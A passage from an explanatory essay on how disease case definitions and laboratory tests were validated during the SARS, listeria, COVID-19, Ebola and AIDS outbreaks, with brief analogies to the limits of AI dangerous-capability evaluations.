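| 21 May | Patients with another explanation excluded | 290 | 65 | 355 | 6 |
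| 15 July, before exclusions | Antibody rule not yet applied | 344 | 74 | 418 | 8 |
| 15 July, after exclusions | Patients without antibodies excluded | 175 | 36 | 211 | 8 |

CDC classified all 100 April cases as suspected, but 23 of them met the WHO's criteria for a probable case. Most of the growth between April and July came from new patients, so the table can't show how much each earlier revision changed the count. The two July rows isolate the effect of the July revision because they count the same people on the same day under two definitions.

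Even the smaller July figure was far from a count of people with SARS. Of the 211 people still included, 203 had never given the late blood sample needed to confirm or rule out infection. In December, 156 cases were still unresolved. Schrag and colleagues, who followed reports until 30 July, kept people who tested negative in their count so that it covered everyone the surveillance system had captured. Health departments reported 1,460 illnesses, of which 398 met the clinical and exposure criteria, including 72 probable cases. Among the 398, laboratories confirmed eight infections and ruled out 206, leaving 184 undetermined. A WHO table of cases up to 7 August 2003 lists 29 probable cases from the United States. Readers who don't know the rules behind these counts could mistake them for counts of different outbreaks.

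The definition also determined when the count would stop. CDC lifted its last SARS travel alerts in July, and ten days later a newly ill traveller could no longer meet the exposure criterion. The agency therefore expected reports to stop by the end of the month.

In Vietnam, where SARS had spread through a hospital, a far larger share of the people counted as cases had the disease. Vu, Leitmeyer and colleagues (2004), in *Clinical Description of a Completed Outbreak of SARS in Vietnam, February–May, 2003*, found antibodies to the virus in 61 of 62 probable patients. The WHO definition they used required signs of pneumonia on an X-ray and excluded people who improved within 48 hours on antibiotics. Every patient after the first was a health worker or a close contact of another case, whereas most US patients had only travelled to an affected area. Much of the difference is probably due to how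 common SARS was among the people suspected of having it, as with cholera in Haiti and Africa.

### What breadth cost

CDC told suspected patients recovering at home to avoid work, school and other public places until ten days after their fever ended. At least 206 people who met the definition did not have SARS. Health workers had to keep phoning doctors for new details, and as patients moved between categories, state and national totals seemed to disagree, which made it harder to explain the situation to the public. Counting people who did not have SARS could also make the disease look milder than it was. On 2 April, CDC suggested that the low US death rate might be partly due to the inclusion of patients with other respiratory illnesses.

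A broad definition causes a different problem in a clinical trial. Muller and colleagues planned a randomised trial of ribavirin, an antiviral drug that doctors in Toronto were giving to SARS patients. They had their first ethics approvals by the end of March, but the trial never began. If they had enrolled everyone who met the WHO's initial definition, some participants would have taken a potentially toxic drug for a disease they did not have, and the results would have been biased towards finding no effect.

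Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug halves the share of SARS patients who need a ventilator, from 20% to 10%. Three quarters of the people in the trial actually have some other illness, and 20% of them need a ventilator whether or not they take the drug. In the trial, 20% of the untreated group and 17.5% of the treated group would then need a ventilator. The drug would appear to cut the risk by an eighth rather than by half, and a small trial could easily find no difference.

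Muller and colleagues suggest stricter entry criteria for trials, such as an abnormal chest X-ray and direct contact with another SARS patient, which would exclude most travellers. They warn that stricter criteria also carry a risk, because patients with more advanced disease may respond less well to treatment. Once a reliable test exists, researchers can reanalyse the results for the participants who had SARS, but by then the participants without it have already taken the drug.

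Officials may therefore need different definitions for different purposes. *Revision of clinical case definitions* (Fitzner, Qasmieh and colleagues, 2017) recommends favouring sensitivity when measuring the size of an outbreak, and says that research may call for more specificity. After the epidemic, CDC made a similar division in its *Revised U.S. Surveillance Case Definition for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (2003). It separated a "report under investigation", a loose category for people whom health departments should monitor, from SARS disease, a stricter category for the national statistics.

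### Listeria in two Italian schools

Investigators can also tighten a definition partway through an investigation. In May 2016, children and staff at two schools near Turin developed fever and stomach illness. *Outbreak of febrile gastroenteritis caused by Listeria monocytogenes 1/2a* (Maurella, Gallina and colleagues, 2018) describes the search for the source. At first, the investigators counted anyone from either school who had at least two of six symptoms: headache, nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, abdominal pain and a temperature above 38°C. The person also had to have fallen ill no earlier than the day before their school's outbreak peaked. The investigators deliberately excluded people who fell ill earlier, accepting that they would miss some cases so that they would count fewer false ones.

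At the first school, 162 people met the definition. Laboratory tests on eight meal samples had found nothing, so the investigators compared what sick and healthy people had eaten. Of the 290 people who had eaten a sliced beef ham, 132 were ill, compared with 11 of the 54 who had not. The ham eaters were therefore 2.23 times as likely to be ill. Halibut was also suspected, because people who had eaten it were 1.48 times as likely to be ill as those who had not.

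The investigators then raised the requirement to three symptoms. The ratio for the ham rose to 3.5, and the ratio for the halibut fell to 1.18, which could easily have been chance. Both changes would be expected if the looser definition had included people with unrelated headaches or upset stomachs. However, the uncertainty range for the ham was 1.30 to 3.84 before the change and 1.5 to 8.3 after it, so the estimates are too imprecise to show that the increase was real.

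Investigators who change a definition after a first look at the results could keep adjusting it until their preferred suspect stands out. The company in the troubleshooting example guarded against this by committing to its 60% threshold before running the quiz. In Italy, laboratories eased this concern with evidence that did not depend on counting symptoms. They found the same strain of listeria in stool samples from five children, two samples of the ham and a cutting machine at the factory that made it.

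The investigators kept the two-symptom rule at the second school. School holidays had delayed the questionnaires there until 20 days after the outbreak, and the investigators worried that people would no longer remember how many symptoms they had had. Ham again had the highest ratio of any food, at 1.4, but the result was not statistically significant.

### COVID-19 in China

Early case definitions can be narrow. China issued seven versions of its COVID-19 definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, describe the first as narrow. To count as a suspected case, a patient needed a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets and had to meet four clinical conditions, including that antibiotics had failed. To confirm the case, a laboratory had to sequence the virus's whole genome.

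The second version dropped the antibiotic condition and accepted a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material and is simpler than sequencing. The third changed only how doctors graded severity. The fourth, on 27 January, accepted links to other places with reported cases and required two kinds of clinical evidence instead of three. The fifth, on 4 February, allowed doctors in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, to diagnose patients from symptoms and a chest scan without a laboratory test. The sixth ended that exception two weeks later, when officials judged that laboratories could keep up. The seventh added antibody tests.

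Tsang and colleagues say the first case definition was narrow partly because knowledge of the disease was limited and partly because investigators were using it to look for an animal source and for infections connected to Wuhan. The definition required a link to Wuhan, so the cases confirmed under it could not show that the virus was spreading among people without one. A dangerous capability evaluation built around a single route to harm likewise cannot show that a model could cause harm by another route.

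To estimate how much the revisions mattered, Tsang and colleagues fitted a model to the number of patients who fell ill each day. They assumed that infections grew at one steady rate until the lockdowns of 23 January and at a different rate afterwards, and that each revision multiplied the share of infections that officials counted. They estimated that this share rose 7.1-fold with the second version, 2.8-fold with the fourth and 4.2-fold with the fifth, which together make an increase of more than eightyfold. They calculated that China would have counted about 232,000 cases by 20 February (with an uncertainty range of 161,000 to 359,000), rather than the 55,508 it reported, if it had used the fifth version throughout and had enough laboratory tests.

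The early epidemic therefore seemed to grow faster than it did. Before the lockdowns, cases appeared to double every 3.6 to 4.5 days, depending on the region, but correcting for the revisions to the case definition lengthened this to 7.0 to 8.7 days. AI testers can make the same mistake. GPT-4 Turbo's large gain at exploiting buffer overflows came from better supporting software, and a chart that left this out would seem to show the model itself improving.

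The size of the individual jumps is less certain. The model counts any departure from steady growth as an effect of the revisions, although laboratories were also expanding their testing during those weeks. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*, a study of online posts and case counts, treats only Hubei's switch to the fifth version, on 12 February, as a major change, and finds no abrupt shifts in the daily counts when the other versions came out. But that study looked at raw counts, in which a gradual change during rapid growth would be hard to see. The February jump is clear either way. China reported 19,198 cases on 12 and 13 February alone, according to *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies*, or 23% of all the cases it had reported by 10 May.

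### Keeping counts comparable

A fixed definition makes it easier to compare counts over long periods, but Fitzner and colleagues accept that officials often have to revise one as they learn more about a disease or get better tests. They list each change the WHO made to its definition of influenza-like illness in 2011 and give the reason for it. For example, the WHO changed "above 38°C" to "38°C or above" because some clinicians rounded slightly higher temperatures down to 38. It also dropped the requirement that the patient have no other diagnosis, since this had excluded people with asthma or heart failure, which can affect the risk from influenza. A reader can tell from this record which patients an older count left out.

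Tsang and colleagues advise analysts to correct for changes in the case definition before estimating how fast an epidemic is growing. They also suggest that when doctors diagnose patients without a laboratory test, officials should test some of those patients so they can correct the totals later. A simpler method, illustrated by CDC's two July totals, is to apply the old and new definitions to the same patients and publish both results.

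Officials also need to specify whether a new rule applies to old cases. In July 2003, CDC began requiring a negative antibody test to be taken at least 28 days after the illness began, rather than 21, to count as conclusive, because some patients developed antibodies late. It applied the longer wait only to new cases, and Schrag and colleagues followed that instruction in their analysis. Applying it to old cases would have changed some patients with negative results back to undetermined.

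CDC's notices usually gave the date of the version they replaced and listed the changes. However, a web archive holds two versions of the 24 May 2003 notice with the same number and time of issue. One, CDC's *Updated Interim U.S. Case Definition for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (2003), gives 30 May as the last date on which a traveller from Toronto could fall ill and still count as a case. The other has no end date.

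## Outbreak practice: measuring a definition once a reliable test exists

Once a reliable laboratory test exists, investigators can check a case definition they wrote without one. They take patients whose symptoms and contacts doctors recorded at the time, work out which of them met the definition, and compare that with each patient's test result. The test may be PCR or serology, which looks for antibodies in the blood. Some investigators use old records and stored blood, while others enrol patients as they arrive.

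The choice of patients determines what the comparison can measure. If investigators test only people who met the definition, they can calculate its positive predictive value but not its sensitivity, because the study excludes the cases the definition missed. Studies from Hong Kong, which had 1,755 SARS cases in 2003, include some with this limitation and some without it.

### SARS in Hong Kong

The Prince of Wales Hospital opened a screening clinic on 12 March 2003, after 52 staff and medical students linked to one ward caught SARS. Rainer, Cameron and colleagues studied 556 people who came to the clinic that month after contact with a SARS patient (*Evaluation of WHO criteria for identifying patients with severe acute respiratory syndrome*, 2003). Of the 97 who proved to have SARS, only 25 met the WHO criteria for a suspected case: a temperature above 38°C, a respiratory symptom and close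 contact with a patient. Another 21 people met the criteria but did not have SARS. The criteria therefore had a sensitivity of 26%, a specificity of about 95% and a positive predictive value of 54%.

The WHO had based its criteria on patients already in hospital. People at an earlier stage of the illness more often had chills and aching muscles and felt generally unwell. A cough did not distinguish them from people without SARS, and their chest X-rays often showed signs of pneumonia before they had a fever.

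No laboratory test existed when the clinic opened, so the doctors made their final diagnoses from contact history, persistent fever, the course of the illness and evidence of pneumonia. Fever and contact were also part of the WHO criteria, and this overlap would tend to make the criteria look more accurate than they were. The antibody test later supported the doctors' diagnoses, with positive results for 98 of 99 people they had diagnosed with SARS and negative results for all 80 people tested from the group they had cleared.

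The WHO definition did somewhat better at Amoy Garden, a housing complex where 323 residents caught SARS. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis versus the World Health Organization case definition* (Wong, Sek and colleagues, 2003) reports a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 86% among residents who came to one emergency department. The doctors knew the definition but used their own judgement, and they identified 91% of cases with a specificity of 96%. Only 49% of the SARS patients had a respiratory symptom when they arrived, so a definition that required one could not have identified more than 49% of them. The doctors could also look at chest X-rays, which were abnormal in 86% of SARS patients and 20% of the others. They were also gaining experience quickly, since about a quarter of the residents they saw had SARS. Wong and colleagues caution that doctors' judgement may be less reliable where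 the disease is rare.

On hospital wards, the positive predictive value was much higher. Chan, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Diagnostic Criteria during SARS Outbreak in Hong Kong*, studied patients admitted to five hospitals with probable SARS under CDC's criteria. They checked for infection using paired serology, which compares blood taken early in the illness with blood taken during recovery. Of 375 patients with usable results, 353 had been infected, a positive predictive value of 94%. It was 98% for patients who had been in close contact with a SARS patient and 67% for those with only a possible contact, such as living in the same building as a cluster of cases. Because all these patients had met the clinical criteria, the study shows how much the type of exposure mattered but not how much the symptoms did.

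Chan and colleagues had to leave out 100 patients, including 63 who died before the 21st day of illness and so could not give the later blood sample. If all 100 had SARS, the positive predictive value would have been 95%, and if none did, it would have been 74%. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, since many of the patients who died likely had SARS.

The screening clinic's 54% and the wards' 94% differ largely because the studies included different groups of people. About 17% of the people at the clinic had SARS, whereas doctors had already examined the ward patients and judged them to be probable cases. Similar criteria missed three quarters of the cases at the clinic, though someone who saw only the ward figure might think the criteria were nearly perfect.

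### Testing a definition on the patients who shaped it

*Sensitivity and Specificity of Suspected Case Definition* (Hsu, Champaloux and colleagues, 2018) compared a WHO definition of suspected Ebola with PCR results from Guinea between March and October 2014. A person could meet the definition in four ways: a high fever plus contact with an Ebola patient or a sick or dead animal; a high fever plus at least three other symptoms; unexplained bleeding; or a sudden, unexplained death. The researchers measured the whole definition and then each part separately.

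| Criterion | People analysed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole definition | 1,412 | 68.9% | 49.6% | 64.2% |
| Exposure | 241 | 74.7% | 67.1% | 82.3% |
| Fever and other symptoms | 1,412 | 57.2% | 62.0% | 66.4% |
| Unexplained bleeding | 1,412 | 9.9% | 86.6% | 49.1% |
| Unexplained death | 1,404 | 14.2% | 92.8% | 72.0% |

The definition missed 249 of 801 people with Ebola and flagged 308 of 611 people without it. Exposure alone seems more sensitive than the whole definition. That would be impossible in a single group, because anyone who met the exposure criterion also met the definition. But the researchers had usable exposure records for only 241 people, and they think this criterion would have scored lower with fuller records. They also had no direct record of unexplained deaths, so they counted anyone whose form recorded a death without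 a cause.

The high specificity for unexplained bleeding is misleading too. Bleeding was uncommon in both groups, but more common in people without Ebola (13.4%) than in people with it (9.9%). In Hsu and colleagues' data, 49% of people with unexplained bleeding had Ebola, compared with 57% of the whole group, yet they interpret the high specificity as meaning that people with unexplained bleeding were more likely to have Ebola.

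Hsu and colleagues warn that even these modest results may be too favourable. Officials may write a definition from what the first recognised patients have in common. Researchers who then test it on patients from the same early period are testing it on the kind of people it describes, while infected people with unusual symptoms may never get a laboratory test.

Suppose 100 people have a disease, 70 with typical symptoms and 30 with unusual ones. A definition based on typical patients catches 63 of the 70 but only 3 of the 30, so its true sensitivity is 66%. If doctors send all the typical patients for testing but only 10 of the others, and the definition catches 1 of those 10, researchers will measure its sensitivity as 64 of 80, or 80%. Doctors in Guinea reduced this problem by testing many people who did not meet the definition. Without those tests, nobody would know about the 249 cases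 it missed.

The SARS criteria performed badly on patients unlike those they were based on, so a definition that does better in one group still needs testing in others. The scoring system in *A prediction rule for clinical diagnosis of severe acute respiratory syndrome* gives points for contact with SARS, a worsening chest X-ray, muscle pain and two blood results. It had a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 81.3%, but the paper recommends validating it in other groups of patients.

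AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake. The first models that developers recognise as having a dangerous capability will probably be ones that existing tests flagged. Those tests would score well when checked against these models, even if they had missed many other capable models.

### How accuracy changed during the COVID-19 pandemic

In a study called Virus Watch, households in England and Wales kept daily records of their symptoms. Fragaszy, Shrotri and colleagues (2022), in *Symptom profiles and accuracy of clinical case definitions for COVID-19*, analysed 9,706 illnesses with a swab result between June 2020 and June 2021, of which 973 were COVID-19. The UK advised people to get tested if they had a cough, a fever, or a loss or change of smell or taste. This definition had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 47%. Adding headache, muscle aches, chills and loss of appetite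 would have raised the sensitivity to 93% and lowered the specificity to 27%.

With the broader definition, 67% more illnesses would have qualified for a test, and the average number of tests needed to find a case would have risen from seven to eight. But the published rates imply that it would have taken about 16 of the extra tests to find each additional case.

Both definitions performed differently as the pandemic went on.

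| Period | UK definition: sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Broader definition: sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2020 | 81% | 31% | 7% | 89% | 18% |
| October–November 2020 | 85% | 41% | 17% | 95% | 20% |
| December 2020–January 2021 | 82% | 46% | 27% | 94% | 27% |
| February–April 2021 | 66% | 56% | 5% | 89% | 31% |
| May–June 2021 | 83% | 49% | 3% | 87% | 31% |

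Specificity was lowest when other respiratory viruses were common and more people without COVID-19 had a cough or a fever. This happened notably in late summer and autumn 2020, during a large outbreak among children of rhinovirus, which causes colds. The UK definition also did worse in children under 16. Its sensitivity was 63% in children, compared with 80% to 84% in the adult age groups, and its specificity was 29%, compared with 48% to 53%. The positive predictive value rose to 27% in the winter wave and fell to 3% by early summer, mostly because COVID-19 had become less common.

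The drop in sensitivity to 66% is harder to interpret. Most of the swab results came from the national testing programme, which used the UK definition to decide who should seek a test. People with COVID-19 who did not meet the definition were therefore less likely to have a result, which would make the definition look more sensitive than it was. Illnesses that met the definition were 4.4 times as likely to have a result as those that did not in September 2020, but only 1.4 times as likely by May 2021. Home tests became widely available in March 2021, and Fragaszy and colleagues suggest that more people with mild illnesses then got tested. If so, the 66% may be closer to the truth than the earlier figures. But the estimate rose to 83% in May and June, when there were only about 30 positive results, so some of this movement could be chance.

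Vega Ocasio, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Case Definitions*, followed staff at two hospitals in Lima, Peru, from July 2022 to June 2023 and had swab results for 89% of their illnesses, compared with 30% in Virus Watch. They checked nine definitions, and the one that used the same symptoms as the UK testing programme had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 33%. The similar sensitivity is mildly reassuring about the British figure, although by then almost all the staff had received booster vaccinations and the virus had changed.

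The definitions in Peru ranged from very strict to very loose. The WHO definition of influenza-like illness, which requires both fever and cough, caught only 21% of COVID-19 cases but had a specificity of 92%. The WHO definition of acute respiratory illness requires just one symptom from a short list that includes cough and runny nose. It caught every case, but it also fitted 98% of all the illnesses, so it barely distinguished COVID-19 from other illnesses and had a specificity of 2.6%. The study's design almost guaranteed the perfect sensitivity, because the researchers counted staff as ill only if they reported at least one of six similar symptoms.

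The nine definitions performed about as well for influenza as for COVID-19. Vega Ocasio and colleagues conclude that countries could use one definition for both diseases. That would make monitoring easier, but the definitions could not tell the two diseases apart. Of the illnesses that met the UK testing criteria, 29% were COVID-19 and 7.5% were influenza, a difference due mainly to COVID-19 being about four times as common among the staff.

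Rewriting the list of symptoms may not help much. Nguyen, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity and Specificity of the WHO Probable SARS-CoV-2 Case Definition*, checked the WHO definition among staff tested at Boston Medical Center in spring 2020. It missed 38 of 109 people with positive PCR tests, a sensitivity of 65%, and its specificity was 75%. All the symptoms that predicted a positive test in their analysis were already in the definition, so they doubt further adjustment would improve it and argue for more laboratory capacity instead. The Amoy Garden doctors also used more than a list of symptoms.

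An AI evaluation could lose accuracy in similar ways. Developers might validate it on one generation of models and then find that the next generation shows the same capability differently. False alarms could also become more common if harmless models came to resemble dangerous ones on the test, as colds resemble COVID-19.

### AIDS in Uganda

Sometimes the laboratory test measures something slightly different from what the definition describes. In October 1985, a WHO workshop in Bangui, Central African Republic, wrote a definition of AIDS for places where hospitals could not diagnose the infections that the existing definition required. An adult needed at least two major signs, such as losing more than 10% of body weight or having diarrhoea for over a month, and at least one minor sign, such as a cough lasting more than a month. Piot, Plummer and colleagues (1988), in the journal *AIDS*,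 report that a limited first check found the workshop's definition had a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity for HIV infection of 60%.

A larger check followed in Uganda in 1987, when Widy-Wirski, Berkley and colleagues compared the definition with HIV antibody tests for 1,328 patients at 15 hospitals (*Evaluation of the WHO Clinical Case Definition for AIDS in Uganda*, 1988). Sensitivity was 55% and specificity 85%, and 73% of the patients who fitted the definition had antibodies (the positive predictive value). Tuberculosis also causes a long-lasting cough, so the researchers tried leaving out coughs from known tuberculosis. Sensitivity fell to 52%, but specificity rose to 92% and the positive predictive value to 83%. They measured this improvement in the same patients, so it might be smaller elsewhere.

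The sensitivity of 55% probably understates how well the definition identified AIDS itself, because an antibody test detects HIV infection, which can precede AIDS by several years. A patient with HIV who came to hospital with a broken leg and had no signs of AIDS would count as a miss, although the definition was right not to classify that patient as having AIDS.

The WHO's expanded 1994 definition required a positive HIV antibody test. This was useful for counting patients, but it meant the antibody test could no longer serve as an independent check on the definition.

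### When the reference standard is wrong

A test for the right thing can still miss cases. Chan and colleagues report that a first PCR test on a nose or throat sample detected only about 60% to 70% of SARS infections, although a second test improved detection. Serology was positive for all 44 SARS patients in the prediction-rule study, but PCR was positive for only about two thirds of them.

HIV antibody tests were more accurate, at least when researchers compared them with other antibody tests. *Serodiagnosis of the acquired immune deficiency syndrome* reports that a common one, ELISA, was positive for 216 of 221 AIDS patients in Kinshasa whose infection had been confirmed by a second antibody test, the Western blot. But both tests would miss an infected person who had no antibodies, and *Isolation of human immune deficiency virus from African AIDS patients* (1987) describes finding the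 virus in people without detectable antibodies. Looking for the virus was not a complete check either, since the researchers found it in only 27 of 35 patients with AIDS.

The effect of such errors depends on whether the definition and the reference standard miss the same people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 people have an infection. The definition correctly flags 240 of them (80% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 280 of the other 700 (60% specificity). The reference standard detects 65% of infections and never gives a false positive.

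If the reference standard misses infections at random, it confirms 195 of them. The definition caught 156 of those, so its measured sensitivity is still 80%. But the 105 infections that the reference standard missed now count as negatives, which makes the definition look worse than it is. Its apparent specificity drops to 55%, and its positive predictive value falls from 46% to 30%.

Now suppose that the definition and the reference standard both tend to miss people with mild illness. The reference standard still detects 195 infections, but the definition catches 180 of them and misses only 15. The measured sensitivity rises to 92%, and the researchers can't tell from the table that this is too high.

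Researchers can reduce these errors by choosing when to test. Leung, Chung and colleagues (2004) note in *SARS-CoV Antibody Prevalence in All Hong Kong Patient Contacts* that their antibody test would detect 80% to 90% of infections early in the illness but essentially all of them a few weeks later. For the same reason, the CDC required a late blood sample to rule out SARS.

Investigators can also combine tests. At Amoy Garden, a patient with clinical signs of SARS counted as confirmed after either a positive antibody test or a positive PCR test, so one test could detect an infection the other missed. Accepting either result also makes a false positive more likely, so the WHO required laboratories to confirm a positive PCR result by testing a different kind of sample, testing a sample from another day, or repeating the test on the original sample. Wong and colleagues left out 35 patients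 whose laboratory results were missing or incomplete. This avoids guessing who was infected, but it can bias the result if those patients differ from the rest.

Statistical methods can also correct for an imperfect reference standard. The simplest scales up the number of confirmed cases to allow for the infections that the standard misses, as with the African cholera patients. A review of 119 cholera studies used a more elaborate version. Latent class analysis treats no test as the truth and instead estimates the accuracy of several tests together from how often they agree. In its simplest form, it assumes that the tests make mistakes independently, so it can fail when they all miss the same people.

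Leung and colleagues used confirmatory tests to look for missed cases. Hong Kong's health department had recorded 3,612 close contacts of SARS patients, and doctors had diagnosed SARS in 505 of them. Months later, the researchers took blood from 1,068 of the others. Their first test had a specificity of 95%, so it would have wrongly flagged about 53 of these people even if none had been infected. The researchers checked each positive result with two further kinds of antibody test, which left only two people with evidence of infection.

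If that rate held for all 3,107 undiagnosed contacts, doctors had missed about six infections. The WHO criteria caught only a quarter of cases at the screening clinic, but Hong Kong's doctors could follow patients for days and X-ray them repeatedly, and they seem to have missed very few infections among these contacts. The survey might have missed some too, since 40% of the people interviewed declined a blood test. Leung and colleagues suggest that some who declined may have feared the stigma of a positive result.

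For AI, the most misleading errors would be those that an evaluation shares with its reference standard. If testers use the same weak prompting in a troubleshooting quiz and in a trial where the model helps novices with laboratory work, a capable model could do badly in both. The trial would then seem to confirm the quiz's false result that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

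## Stand-in and spiked samples in laboratory tests

Investigators in Hong Kong, Guinea and Lima could check a case definition because they had a laboratory test for the infection. The laboratory test needs checking too, but early in an outbreak its developers may have no samples from infected people. They can use a proxy positive, which is an available substitute related to the target. They can also make spiked samples by adding a known positive, for example by mixing viral genetic material into a healthy person's saliva.

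In January 2020, virologists at the Charité hospital in Berlin and several partner laboratories used both methods to develop a test for COVID-19. *Detection of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) by real-time RT-PCR* (Corman, Landt and colleagues, 2020) explains that in earlier outbreaks the virologists had always had the virus to work with. This time they had neither the virus nor any patient specimens.

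### A test designed from the virus's relatives

The test uses PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark the stretch to copy, and another piece, the probe, gives off light as the copies build up. If the primers match the virus poorly, the test may copy little or nothing, so designers need to know the virus's genetic sequence.

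Corman and colleagues began work before anyone had published the new virus's genome. They had only social media reports of a SARS-like virus, which they assumed were right. They took 729 sequences of SARS-related viruses from a public database, removed duplicates and artificial sequences, and aligned the remaining 375 to design candidate tests. After the first genome of the new virus appeared online on 10 January, they chose the three candidates that matched it best, each targeting a different gene (E, RdRp or N). The WHO had a first version of the protocol by 13 January.

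The genome confirmed that the new virus was related to SARS, and it let the designers compare their primers with the target letter by letter. It could not show whether the test would work in the laboratory. AI evaluators have less to go on. If they ran the trial that Righetti sketches, in which novices try to make a relatively harmless virus with an AI mentor, they could not compare that task with making a dangerous virus and count the differences.

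### Two substitutes for the virus

The genomes of the new virus and the 2003 SARS virus are about 80% similar, according to *A one-step, one-tube real-time RT-PCR based assay* (Dharavath, Yadav and colleagues, 2020). Corman and colleagues therefore used SARS virus grown in cell culture as a proxy positive. They diluted its genetic material, RNA, until the tests began to fail. This gave them a detection limit, the number of RNA copies per reaction at which a test comes up positive 95% of the time. They then repeated the experiment with synthetic RNA that exactly matched the parts of the new virus that the tests detect.

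| Material | E gene test | RdRp gene test |
|---|---|---|
| SARS virus | 5.2 copies | 3.8 copies |
| SARS virus, second laboratory with other reagents | 3.2 copies | 3.7 copies |
| Synthetic RNA of the new virus | 3.9 copies | 3.6 copies |

These limits are close to the best that any test could achieve. If a sample averages three copies per reaction, about 5% of reactions will contain no copies by chance (e⁻³), so even a perfect test would detect the target in only about 95% of them. The rule of three uses the same arithmetic.

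The tests could detect very small amounts of RNA from the whole genome of the SARS virus, a different virus from their target. The synthetic RNA had the right sequence, but only in short stretches and without the rest of the virus. The two substitutes complemented each other, but no sample combined the right sequence with a whole virus, and none of the positive material came from a sick person. Corman and colleagues were therefore inferring from substitutes when they wrote in their abstract that the method "reliably detects 2019-nCoV", the virus's name at the time.

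A low detection limit also doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. Laboratories call the detection limit "analytical sensitivity", so the two are easy to confuse. A test that can find four copies in a tube will still miss a patient whose swab picked up none. The first PCR tests for SARS missed many infections in 2003.

The designers also used the SARS virus to decide which tests to keep. They set the N gene test aside because it was slightly less sensitive, and recommended the E gene test for screening and the RdRp test for confirming positive results. Nobody could know yet whether the three tests would rank the same way on the new virus.

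Other laboratories could also use SARS RNA as a control to check that their equipment and chemicals were working. The control could be mistaken for a real case, so Corman and colleagues gave the RdRp test two probes. One reacts to both SARS and the new virus, and the other only to the new virus. If SARS RNA from the control got into a patient's sample, only the first probe would light up.

If people were catching the virus separately from animals, different patients might carry noticeably different versions, so the designers also tried the E gene test on droppings from six European bats infected with more distant relatives of SARS. It detected the virus in all six samples. They reasoned that it would probably detect the Asian relatives too, which is plausible, but they had no Asian bat samples to test.

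### The check on false alarms

The designers could check for false alarms with real samples, because hospitals had plenty from people with other infections. Five laboratories in Germany, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and the UK supplied 297. They included 62 samples with one of the four coronaviruses that cause common colds, five with the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), and many with influenza and other respiratory viruses. Doctors were most likely to confuse patients with these infections with COVID-19 patients, so the samples were a harder check than samples from healthy volunteers would have been.

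The tests produced no false positives in the final results, so by the rule of three, the false-positive rate for patients like these was probably below about 1%. That is reassuring for patients with a strong reason to be tested, but less so for mass screening. If one person in 1,000 were infected and the false-positive rate were 1%, about nine in ten positive results would be wrong.

Four reactions gave a weak signal at first but were negative when the laboratories repeated them. Corman and colleagues attributed the signals to handling problems while staff were hurrying to introduce a new test. They had good reasons to think so, since the signals did not follow any particular virus and 120 reactions with only water had given none. But staff in ordinary laboratories were also about to introduce the test in a hurry. If the four signals came from four patients and counted as errors, the false-alarm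 rate could be as high as about 3%.

### What the designers learned later

By May 2020, laboratories had the real virus, and the RdRp test proved weaker than the E gene test. Pillonel and colleagues had written to the journal, *Eurosurveillance*, about mismatches between the RdRp test and the virus's sequence. Corman and Drosten (2020) acknowledged in *Authors' response* that the test gave "somewhat higher Ct values" than the E gene test. A Ct value is the number of copying cycles a test needs before its signal appears. Each cycle roughly doubles the material, so a test that needs one extra cycle performs as if the sample contained about half as much virus.

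Corman and Drosten said that experiments had ruled out the mismatches as the cause, and cited a comparison of seven sets of primers and probes by Nalla and colleagues. As the test's designers, they blamed its general design, such as a primer that probably binds less firmly than the other parts. Whatever the cause, the two substitutes, SARS virus and synthetic RNA, had not exposed the problem. In the Charité experiments, the RdRp test had done slightly better than the E gene test on both.

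A slower signal does not necessarily mean missed infections, and the reply gives no figure for how many patients the RdRp test missed. The test would be most likely to miss patients with very little virus, who might test positive on the E gene test and then negative on the RdRp test meant to confirm the result.

The virus also changed. Corman and Drosten cite a report linking failures in the E gene part of a commercial Roche test to a single-letter change in the virus's genome. Developers could not have found this problem using synthetic RNA copied from the first published genome, however often they repeated the experiment. Corman and Drosten recommended continuously checking tests against circulating strains, and asked manufacturers to publish which parts of the genome their tests target so that others could do these checks.

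### The request to retract the paper

In November 2020, about 20 people petitioned *Eurosurveillance* to retract the January paper, alleging "scientific and methodological blemishes", according to Retraction Watch's *On COVID-19 PCR testing paper* (2021). They also objected that the peer review was too fast and that two of the paper's authors sat on the journal's editorial board.

ICSLS's *Addendum* (2021), a follow-up by the critics, argued that the method needed internal controls to allow for differences between swabs. An internal control typically looks for human genetic material in the same sample. If it finds none, the swab probably failed, and a negative result means little. The January paper does not describe an internal control, but the later test by Dharavath and colleagues has one, and their software labels a sample invalid rather than negative if it finds neither viral nor human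 material. Spiked samples would not have shown the need for this control, because laboratory staff add the virus directly and don't have to take a good swab.

The journal gave its answer in *Response to retraction request and allegations of misconduct and scientific flaws* (2021). Two independent experts had agreed to be on standby for the paper and reviewed it within hours. The two board members had played no part in the decision to publish, and the journal kept them out of its investigation. Five outside laboratory experts assessed the scientific complaints and found the paper adequate for its purpose, given the limited data and material available at the time. The journal concluded that the paper did not meet the criteria for retraction.

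That is a reasonable judgement of the paper as a first step, but it does not show how often the test missed infected patients. The journal's case also depended on follow-up work by others. The journal noted that any laboratory adopting the method would check that it was fit for purpose, and that laboratories worldwide had done so and had since improved it.

### The FDA's rules for spiked samples

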